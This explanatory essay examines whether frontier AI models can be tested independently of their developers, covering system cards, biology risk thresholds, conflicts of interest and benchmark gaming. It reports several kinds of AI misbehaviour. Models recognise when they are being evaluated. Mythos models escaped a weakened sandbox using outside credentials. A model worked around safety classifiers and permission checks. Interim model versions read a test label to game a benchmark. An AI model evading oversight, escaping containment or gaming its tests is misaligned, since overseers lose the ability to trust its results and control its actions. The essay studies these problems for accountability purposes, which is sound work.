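# Can AI models be evaluated independently of the companies that build them?

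## How AI models are tested and who tests them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well the company behind it manages its risks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyze its responses. Companies that train and release models are called developers, and the few that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They use evaluations to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards and whether to release it.

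Governments, customers and insurers also care about the test results, but they rarely produce them. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier developers largely control the choice of tests and testers, the funding, and what the public learns. Independent evaluation would give at least some of that control to people who do not answer to the developer.

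### One test, from question to release

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, along with a system card, a report in which a developer describes a model's tests and their results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers dozens of evaluations. The one on virology shows how the process works.

Testers have to choose what to measure, and they can't always measure a danger directly. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Testing this with novices and a real pathogen would be too dangerous, so OpenAI relies on indirect evidence. It hypothesizes that novices mostly get stuck on laboratory work, especially on troubleshooting and the tacit know-how that people pick up at the bench, and it runs four tests of that kind of knowledge.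 If the hypothesis is wrong, the four scores are much weaker evidence about the danger.

The virology test has 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model has to pick out the true ones.

Elicitation is the work testers put into prompts, tools and training to get a model to perform as well as it can. Too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI tried different prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), but still describes its results as a lower bound because longer runs or further training might reveal more ability.

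A test's result can depend on how refusals are scored. On the virology questions, an answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false one, and Astra scored 55.78%. But OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous requests, and Astra declined some of the questions, so it's unclear whether it could have answered them. OpenAI therefore also reports a score of 63.11%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. Both virology scores lead to the same conclusion. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, however, the scoring rule determines whether Astra reaches the 80% threshold, because it scored 63.33% without the adjustment and 90% with it.

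A percentage score also needs a point of comparison. The 36 virologists who took SecureBio's test averaged 22.1%, and a score of 30.8% put an expert at the 78th percentile. OpenAI rounded that to 31% and made it the threshold, and Astra scored far above it. Astra also passed the tacit-knowledge test, once refusals were counted as correct, and a test built on unpublished lab procedures, but it fell short on one about repairing published protocols. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High, as a precaution. It admitted that two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to distinguish between them. It also acknowledged that laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

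The decision to release came last. OpenAI compiled an internal report on its safeguards, which outsiders can see in summary. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

SecureBio wrote the virology questions that OpenAI ran, and also ran its own tests on a pre-release version of Astra. Its score was 57.8%, because it left refused questions out of the count. One model therefore has three scores on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing models), and none of them is a mistake. The phrase "outside test" is also ambiguous, since outsiders may have written the test, run it, or both. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting one sometimes blurs. The paper distinguishes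 development by governments, by governments with contractors, by outside organizations on grants, and by the AI companies themselves.

### Capability, behavior and safety practices

The virology questions test capability, meaning what a model can do, while other tests measure behavior, meaning what it tends to do. In one simple behavioral test, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the model's final message fails to mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra.

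Other evaluations examine the company itself. When Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, the nonprofit METR reviewed the company's methodology, test results and description of its safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count this review among the first audits of a frontier developer. In an audit, a qualified party systematically checks an organization's claims and practices. More recently, METR and Redwood Research examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Such work is still unusual. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments dealt mostly with capability, increasingly with behavior, and comparatively little with governance or safety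 culture.

A clean result on a test of behavior deserves less confidence than a high score on a test of capability. Solving a hard problem shows that a model can do it, unless it saw the answer in training, but behaving well in a thousand trials shows only that it behaves well in trials like those. OpenAI reports that Astra made no attempt to get around a safety reviewer in one set of tests, and the company warns that this does not establish how the model will treat restrictions elsewhere.

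### In-house, commissioned and uninvited evaluators

In-house evaluation is testing done by the model's developer. The developer's staff have the model months before anyone else and know how they trained it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

In commissioned evaluation, an outside body tests the model under an agreement with the developer. The agreement need not involve a fee, but it usually gives the evaluator access that ordinary users lack. For example, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, without the filter that would normally block biological content. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems.

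Uninvited evaluation is testing by outsiders who have no agreement with the developer, such as academics, or customers who want to know what they are buying. They can choose their own questions and publish what they like. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, lists further advantages: a far larger pool of researchers, wider coverage, freedom from conflicts of interest, and speed when a new problem turns up. However, these outsiders see only what every user sees. Some security research also breaks a developer's terms of use, so researchers need legal protection to do it safely.

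The phrase "third party" causes a lot of confusion because people use it differently. *FLARE-AI* reserves it for evaluators with no contract and calls contracted ones "second party". Most others use it more loosely. Brundage and colleagues apply it to METR's work with developers, and OpenAI applies it to tests it arranged with the security company Irregular. A statement that a third party tested a model therefore does not show whether the developer chose the tester and agreed the terms, which readers often want to know.

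A handful of organizations do most of this outside work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research specializes in deception by AI models. Redwood Research is a nonprofit focused on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), whose members include *Frontier AI Auditing* lead author Miles Brundage, studies how audits of frontier developers should work. METR, AVERI, SecureBio and others coordinate on shared standards through the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group formed in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation.

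Two government bodies also test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute does so under voluntary agreements with developers, and in October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar testing with substantially fewer resources than the UK institute. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized safety evaluators, public and private, have a few hundred full-time staff in total.

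### How reliable the tests are

An independent evaluator can still make mistakes. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization separate from the developers. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. In June 2026 it released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The old version was therefore roughly right for comparing models but understated their mathematical ability.

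Developers make similar mistakes. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the original runs. It is also retiring a test of protein binding, partly because some interim versions of the model had used a label containing "single_true" in the test software to determine how many answers were correct. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known software vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspects that the model had memorized some of them during training.

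Test results may not show how an AI model will perform in the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative about anything beyond the specific settings of the test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, reached a similar view. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the report's finding that evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says the problem grows as testers move from single models to systems of several interacting agents, because each layer adds new sources of variation.

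Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo saw little misbehavior, but given that figure and the short time, it declined to treat the result as substantial evidence either way. That seems right, because its data cannot show whether the model would behave as well when it did not suspect a test.

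Three days is short even for this field. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing Astra, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, at least 20 are often necessary. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers also often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they run out of queries before they finish testing.

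System cards leave out much of what readers would need to check the test results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several system cards against a list of details that a good report should include. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

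The tests are still useful. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considers them some of the industry's best evidence about safety, and Mallen thinks they are fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat at tasks in pursuit of some longer-term goal. OpenAI and SecureBio scored Astra separately, using different rules, and both found that it did far better than the average virologist on the same kind of question. Evaluations can currently show fairly well that a model is able to do something, but they are a poor way to establish that it is safe.

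Outsiders run into these limits sooner than developers do, because developers can rerun a test later. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's defenses against misuse for hacking and that its own testing had confirmed the fix. The UK AI Security Institute was unable to test the final configuration properly. Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. That September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute a chance to test it first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The people who know a model best work for its developer, and most people with no stake in the results know far less about it.

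## When the company that builds a model also tests it

Economists call a firm vertically integrated when it controls successive stages of production, such as an oil company that owns wells, refineries and gas stations. Such a firm could buy what it needs at each stage. Economists usually say it does the work itself because contracts with outsiders are costly to write and enforce, secrets leak, and an indispensable supplier can raise its price. They also commonly worry that an integrated firm will shut out its rivals.

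AI developers are vertically integrated in that they both build models and test them. Testing is an unusual stage for a company to own because it produces information about the product. Much of that information is for customers, governments and the public, who often can't tell whether it is any good, whereas drivers soon notice if a refinery makes bad gasoline. The main worry is therefore whether anyone outside the company should believe the results.

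### Five stages of testing

A developer can control any of five stages: writing the test, running it, reporting the results, setting the threshold at which a risk counts as serious, and deciding whether to release the model. It may control some of these stages but not others. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both use SecureBio's virology test, which neither of them wrote, but each chose its own threshold. OpenAI's is 31%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 treats a score as notable from 22.1%, the virologists' average. A model that scored 25% would therefore exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, well above both, so the difference doesn't matter for current models.

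Running the test involves choices too. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test to suit newer models. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%. On the new one, they scored 55% and 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but they show that how a company runs a test can affect the score even when an outsider wrote it.

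The developer also decides which tests stay in the system card. Anthropic plans to drop another SecureBio test, which measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past screening at gene-synthesis companies. The company doubts that the scores reveal much about whether the DNA would work in practice.

A company's control over several stages of testing matters most when a result is unfavorable. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons, but Anthropic had set the threshold, reported the score, and decided how much the score counted.

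Integration is therefore a matter of degree. Anthropic ran most evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, but it developed two of its biology tests with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, and METR tested the model's ability to automate AI research. Anthropic writes that outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions. An uninvited academic test is much less integrated, since outsiders write, run and report it. The developer still normally keeps the last two stages, because an alarming academic result does not oblige it to act.

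### Three related problems

Vertical integration is different from conflict of interest, though people often confuse the two. An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose by what the evaluation finds. Integration usually creates such a conflict, but moving the test out of the company may not remove it. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an outside evaluator who needs repeat business from developers has an incentive to produce favorable assessments.

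Capture happens when an overseer that was once separate from those it oversees comes to serve their interests. This could happen to a government institute, but not to a developer's own testing team, which works for the developer from the start.

Industry can also dominate AI research by employing the researchers, owning the computers and paying for academic work. If Google wrote a benchmark and OpenAI used it, industry would have more influence over how the field measures progress, but OpenAI would not be judging its model by a test it wrote. Statistics on how many benchmarks industry writes therefore don't by themselves show how often companies test models on their own benchmarks.

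### From government funders to technology companies

Developers used to have less control over the tests. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the history of AI research up to 2021, using interviews, archives and computational analysis. In the field's first decades, US government funders gave researchers large grants and little oversight. Researchers judged progress as most scientists do, through peer review and gradual consensus. But rival camps disagreed about how to build a thinking machine, their projects fell short of the early hype, and they lost much of their funding in the 1980s.

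The US government then pushed the field toward benchmarking. Researchers competed on tasks of military or commercial interest, and their standing depended on how accurately their systems made predictions on example datasets. This showed funders a clear return on their investment. It also helped researchers, because others had to take a better score seriously, whatever they thought of the theory behind it.

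Outsiders had a great deal of control over evaluation from the late 1980s, and Koch and Peterson credit it with much of the field's later progress. But they also think benchmarks rewarded accuracy and neglected other things scientists value, such as being able to explain why a system works. In their view, this helped a single approach, ever-larger deep learning models, crowd out the alternatives. An outside body that sets the tests has its own interests, and a whole field may end up working toward them.

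From 2012 onward, large technology companies invested heavily in data and computing power, and began to replace government as the strongest outside influence on the field. A government agency that funded several competing teams had no obvious reason to prefer one team's system, but the technology companies were building systems themselves.

### Who writes and chooses the benchmarks now

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on who controls benchmarks. It covers the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 builders, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The announcements mentioned 231 different benchmarks.

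Most of these benchmarks are of little use for comparing companies, because 63.2% were highlighted by only one builder and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few were widely used, such as GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Baack and colleagues conclude that builders use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress that suits their market position.

That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers alone don't establish it. The dataset includes models that generate images, audio and video, which need different tests, so some of the fragmentation would exist even if every company chose its benchmarks in good faith. The figures do show that a buyer who reads two announcements will often find no benchmark in common.

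Baack and colleagues also looked up where the benchmarks' authors worked. The table gives the shares for all the highlighted benchmarks and for those released in 2025.

| Benchmarks highlighted by | Industry authors, all benchmarks | Academic authors, all benchmarks | Industry authors, 2025 benchmarks | Academic authors, 2025 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 builders | 43.9% | 39.0% | 49.3% | 33.0% |
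| 7 Western builders | 52.3% | 38.2% | 64.5% | 27.9% |
| 4 Chinese builders | 42.6% | 42.8% | 46.2% | 45.4% |

Industry's share is larger among newer benchmarks, and much larger for Western builders. Government employees made up 0.4% of authors overall, although governments may have funded some of the academics.

"Industry" in this table means any company, so the table doesn't show how often a developer highlights a benchmark that it wrote itself. It is evidence that industry dominates the writing of tests, but only indirect evidence of vertical integration. The percentages also count authors, so one benchmark with a very long author list can shift them. All the announcements date from 2025, so the older benchmarks in the sample are the ones that companies still found worth mentioning, and these may not be typical of their time.

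The study also leaves out system cards, where developers report most of their safety tests. A company that picks flattering mathematics benchmarks for a press release may not be as selective when it reports test results on biological weapons. The way one developer handled a dangerous capability offers some evidence on this.

### Anthropic's higher biology threshold

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organizations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity.

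Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. As a precaution, Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having reached it. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defined a model as crossing CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

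Anthropic wrote this definition and can revise it. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. There are good reasons to revise a threshold as a company learns more, but a revision can make it stricter or looser, so readers comparing verdicts over time need to check whether the threshold changed.

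Like OpenAI, Anthropic relies on substitutes for a real attempt to build a weapon. In one, experts work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemists, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0. Ratings from so few people, who disagree so much, can't be very precise.

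Another substitute is a planning exercise. Anthropic, working with the outside firm Frontier Design Group, gave five biologists 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each biologist was paired with an expert in language models, and two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. Independent experts graded the plans and couldn't reliably tell which were the specialists'. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

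That sounds uncomfortably close to the CB-2 threshold, which is about replacing scarce expertise. But matching a plant pathologist with a PhD falls well short of matching a world leader, and five teams are a small sample. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses, including a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgment, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. It had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5 some months earlier, but called that one "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

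The evidence for Mythos 5.2 was again mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. In two new exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, 27 of the 32 participants thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

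Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews the major system cards, agreed. He thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have put the model past the threshold. But he wanted to know what higher number would have done so, and he doubted that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

I think the question about the number is the more serious of the two.

The definition of CB-2 includes no score, and each new model is only somewhat better than the last, so a verdict of "not yet" can keep looking reasonable until a model reaches CB-2. A fixed score would be hard to choose, though, because the exercises change from one model to the next. Anthropic also takes a precaution in case its verdict is wrong. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking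 behavior* (2026).

Mowshowitz's agreement carries some weight because, in the same review, he objected to Anthropic's decision on another threshold, for models that dramatically speed up research. One reason Anthropic gave in September for saying that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed that threshold was that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. A numerical threshold makes it easier to dispute such decisions, but Anthropic still makes them.

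On biology, though, Mowshowitz was judging evidence that Anthropic had gathered and published. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model before release, according to Help Net Security, but Anthropic made the judgment on CB-2 itself.

### The case for testing in-house

Developers have good reasons to test their own models, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out several. The Forum is an industry body whose members include frontier developers, so it has a stake, but its arguments are strong.

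Inside knowledge gives a company a large advantage in testing its own model. Anthropic tests multiple snapshots of a model during training, including versions without safeguards, and it monitors how the model behaves when its own staff use it. This monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An outsider who had the model for a few days would probably have missed something so rare.

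Outsiders also find it hard to repeat a developer's tests. They may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a lot of time and computing power. The Frontier Model Forum adds that some tests depend on trade secrets or on infrastructure that a company cannot securely share. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this problem, such as letting outsiders work on the company's own servers. But governments can have an advantage over developers, who lack access to classified information about weapons.

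Speed is another advantage of in-house testing. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that if a serious harm may be near and no adequate test exists, whoever can create one fastest should do so. That will often be the developer, which can start without negotiating a contract.

Perhaps the best argument for developers testing their own models is that they can fix what they find. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. An outside evaluator could have reported the problem, but only Anthropic could retrain the model. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the 5.2 models were also the recent Claude models that most often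 expressed suspicion that they were being tested, which may partly explain their better behavior.

A company may not notice its own mistakes, even though it knows its systems best. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the gap because it affected contractors' chats rather than the public product. Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report.

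The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders can confirm a developer's results, try different methods and supply missing expertise, and that their work should complement internal testing without replacing it. Its arguments for in-house testing are the developer's knowledge of the model, speed, security and ability to fix faults. These are much better reasons for a developer to write and run tests than for it to set the threshold alone or choose which results the public sees. A developer could reply that outsiders who don't know how models fail would set bad thresholds. That is a reason to consult the developer, not to let it decide alone, since most of the people a new biological weapon would harm are neither its shareholders nor its staff.

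## How a conflict of interest changes test results

A developer can publish a misleading test result even if every number in it is true. Testing a model involves many small decisions, most with more than one defensible option. Someone who hopes for a particular result can keep choosing the option that favors it, often without noticing.

Researchers who study drug trials have worked on this problem for decades. They think a sponsor can influence a study through the framing of its questions, its design, conduct and analysis, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions (Medical Xpress, *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017). A sponsor could influence AI tests in much the same ways.

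### Small decisions that move a score

A developer chooses which tests to report, and Baack and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks developers highlight appear in only one developer's announcements. A developer also chooses how to compare its model with others. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight of the teams reran the rival models under the same conditions as their own, while 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, because a team can't run every rival's model. But if a team spends weeks finding the best prompt for its own model and takes a rival's score from an old report, part of the gap between the two scores comes from the extra work on the prompt.

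The choice of prompt alone can change a model's ranking. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search and compare it. They had AI models write about 40 plausible prompts for each of 11 tasks, checked that the prompts made sense, and compared the resulting scores with each model's published score on a public leaderboard. Most models' published scores were above the median for plausible prompts, though some were far below it. When one model used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development without trying to inflate the score. All six models were small, so the effect on frontier models could be larger or smaller.

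The choice of scoring rule can also change which agent ranks higher. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two benchmarks that test how well AI agents make software run faster. Eight agents appear on both, which gives 28 pairs, and the two leaderboards rank nine of those pairs in opposite order. Rescoring one benchmark's results with a rule like the other's reduced that number to six, although the agents' work was the same. No developer had picked the rule in this case, but a developer that sees its results before choosing between two reasonable rules can choose the one that makes its agent look better.

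A conflict of interest can also affect the timing of checks and tests, which is harder to spot. A team tends to look for bugs when its score is disappointing and publish when the score is good, so bugs that lower scores get fixed more often than bugs that raise them, even if all the bugs are real. A developer might also test an early version of a model for dangers and then release a later, more capable version.

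Finally, somebody has to say what the score means. People with other hopes might not have called Anthropic's result on harmful manipulation inconclusive.

### High scores that sell and low scores that reassure

Whether a developer wants a high score depends on the test. Customers and investors reward high scores in programming or mathematics, but a high score on a test of danger may oblige the company to add safeguards, delay a release or answer questions from a government. The same company therefore has a reason to work hard at elicitation on the first kind of test and to stop early on the second. Two hypothetical examples show how this works.

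In a hypothetical example, a developer trains ten equally good variants of a model. Each would score 60 on a perfectly precise test, but the actual test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of scores land between 58 and 62. The developer publishes only the highest. If the errors are normally distributed, the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score averages 60 + 1.54 × 2, or about 63. A rival with a better model, whose true score is 62, would usually rank lower if it tested only once. If the developer retested its winning variant on fresh questions, the expected score would be 60.

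Real variants differ in quality, so some of the gain from picking the best one is genuine. If the variants' true scores also varied, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best published score would average about 64.4. The true score of the chosen variant would average about 62.2, so about half the gain would be due to luck.

In the second example, a danger test has 100 tasks, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 50 or more. One team gives the model a plain prompt, no tools and a single attempt at each task, and it solves 41. Another team spends three weeks building tools, allowing retries and training the model not to refuse, and the same model solves 62. The first team can truthfully report 41, which is below the threshold, and the developer releases the model without the extra safeguards.

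Repeating the test fixes the first problem but not the second. The lucky variant's score falls on new questions, whereas the weakly elicited model would score about 41 every time, and that consistency would make the result look more trustworthy. Someone would have to try harder to elicit the model's abilities to discover the mistake, or the report would have to describe the testers' effort in enough detail to show how little they did. This is one reason it matters that outside evaluators often get only a few days to test.

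### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The closest real case to the ten variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where anyone can type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. The method assumes that each AI model's results are an unbiased sample of its performance.

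*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some companies tested several anonymous variants at once and did not have to publish the scores of those they didn't release. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for vision. Google had ten. No academic laboratory tested any private models in the months the study covered.

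Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they ran an experiment. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the outcome as well as a way to test it. They submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

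LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that every company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that the scores of the two identical models had overlapping margins of error. The margins did overlap, since each was around 20 points either way. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the best of many scores benefits from random variation, and wider margins mean more variation to choose from.

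The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another, which can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

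The calculation used for the ten variants gives a rough check. If margins of 20 points are ordinary 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would gain about 20 points by chance. That is far less than 100 points, but enough to overtake several competitors on a crowded leaderboard. The gain would also be temporary. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

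LMArena adds that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. This is true when the variants really differ, but the public would still learn something from the other scores. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena's first public response skipped this issue. He argued that if companies can submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the winner, the leaderboard encourages gaming and hides useful information about how well they are doing.

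Private testing also supplies companies with data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. In their training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena. LMArena replied that this is weak evidence of how real people would vote, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. Still, the experiment shows that training on Arena data can make a model much better at one kind of test while bringing limited benefits on other tasks.

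None of this establishes that Meta chose its public model by its Arena score. The most direct evidence about Llama 4 comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes him as saying in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. That is more than an innocent choice among defensible options, because readers normally assume that one model earned all the scores in an announcement.

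### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The FrontierMath case raises a different problem, since a developer may have seen the answers. When OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024, it advertised the model's score on the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI owned them and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was holding back for independent tests. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

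Epoch AI's contract also required it to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. The public learned about the funding then, and about the ownership and access later. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know these details.

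Access to the test problems matters because a model that has trained on the answers can score well without being able to solve the problems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a 2023 test by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems as long as they had been posted online before September 5, 2021. The same review cites an analysis of 30 models, only nine of which had developers who reported the overlap between training and test data. Even without training on the problems, a developer could benefit by using them to choose among versions of a model.

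OpenAI had agreed not to train on FrontierMath, but only verbally, according to a statement by Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it broke the agreement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the problems held back. The case is therefore evidence of a serious conflict of interest and late disclosure, not of a false score. It also shows that readers can trust a benchmark too much because outsiders wrote it, since they usually can't see the contract behind it.

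### What outside checks can measure so far

Comparing developers' scores with outsiders' scores on the same tests is the obvious way to find out how much developers flatter their models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 public results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so no comparison was possible. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups.

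That is a lot of disagreement, but it doesn't show that developers' scores were higher. Organizations may have used different settings, and the 5% cutoff ignores random variation. Reuel and colleagues checked 180 combinations that both the developer and an outsider had reported for the basic details needed to rerun a test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details on average, and developers supplied none. Without them, readers can't tell how well a test drew out a model's abilities.

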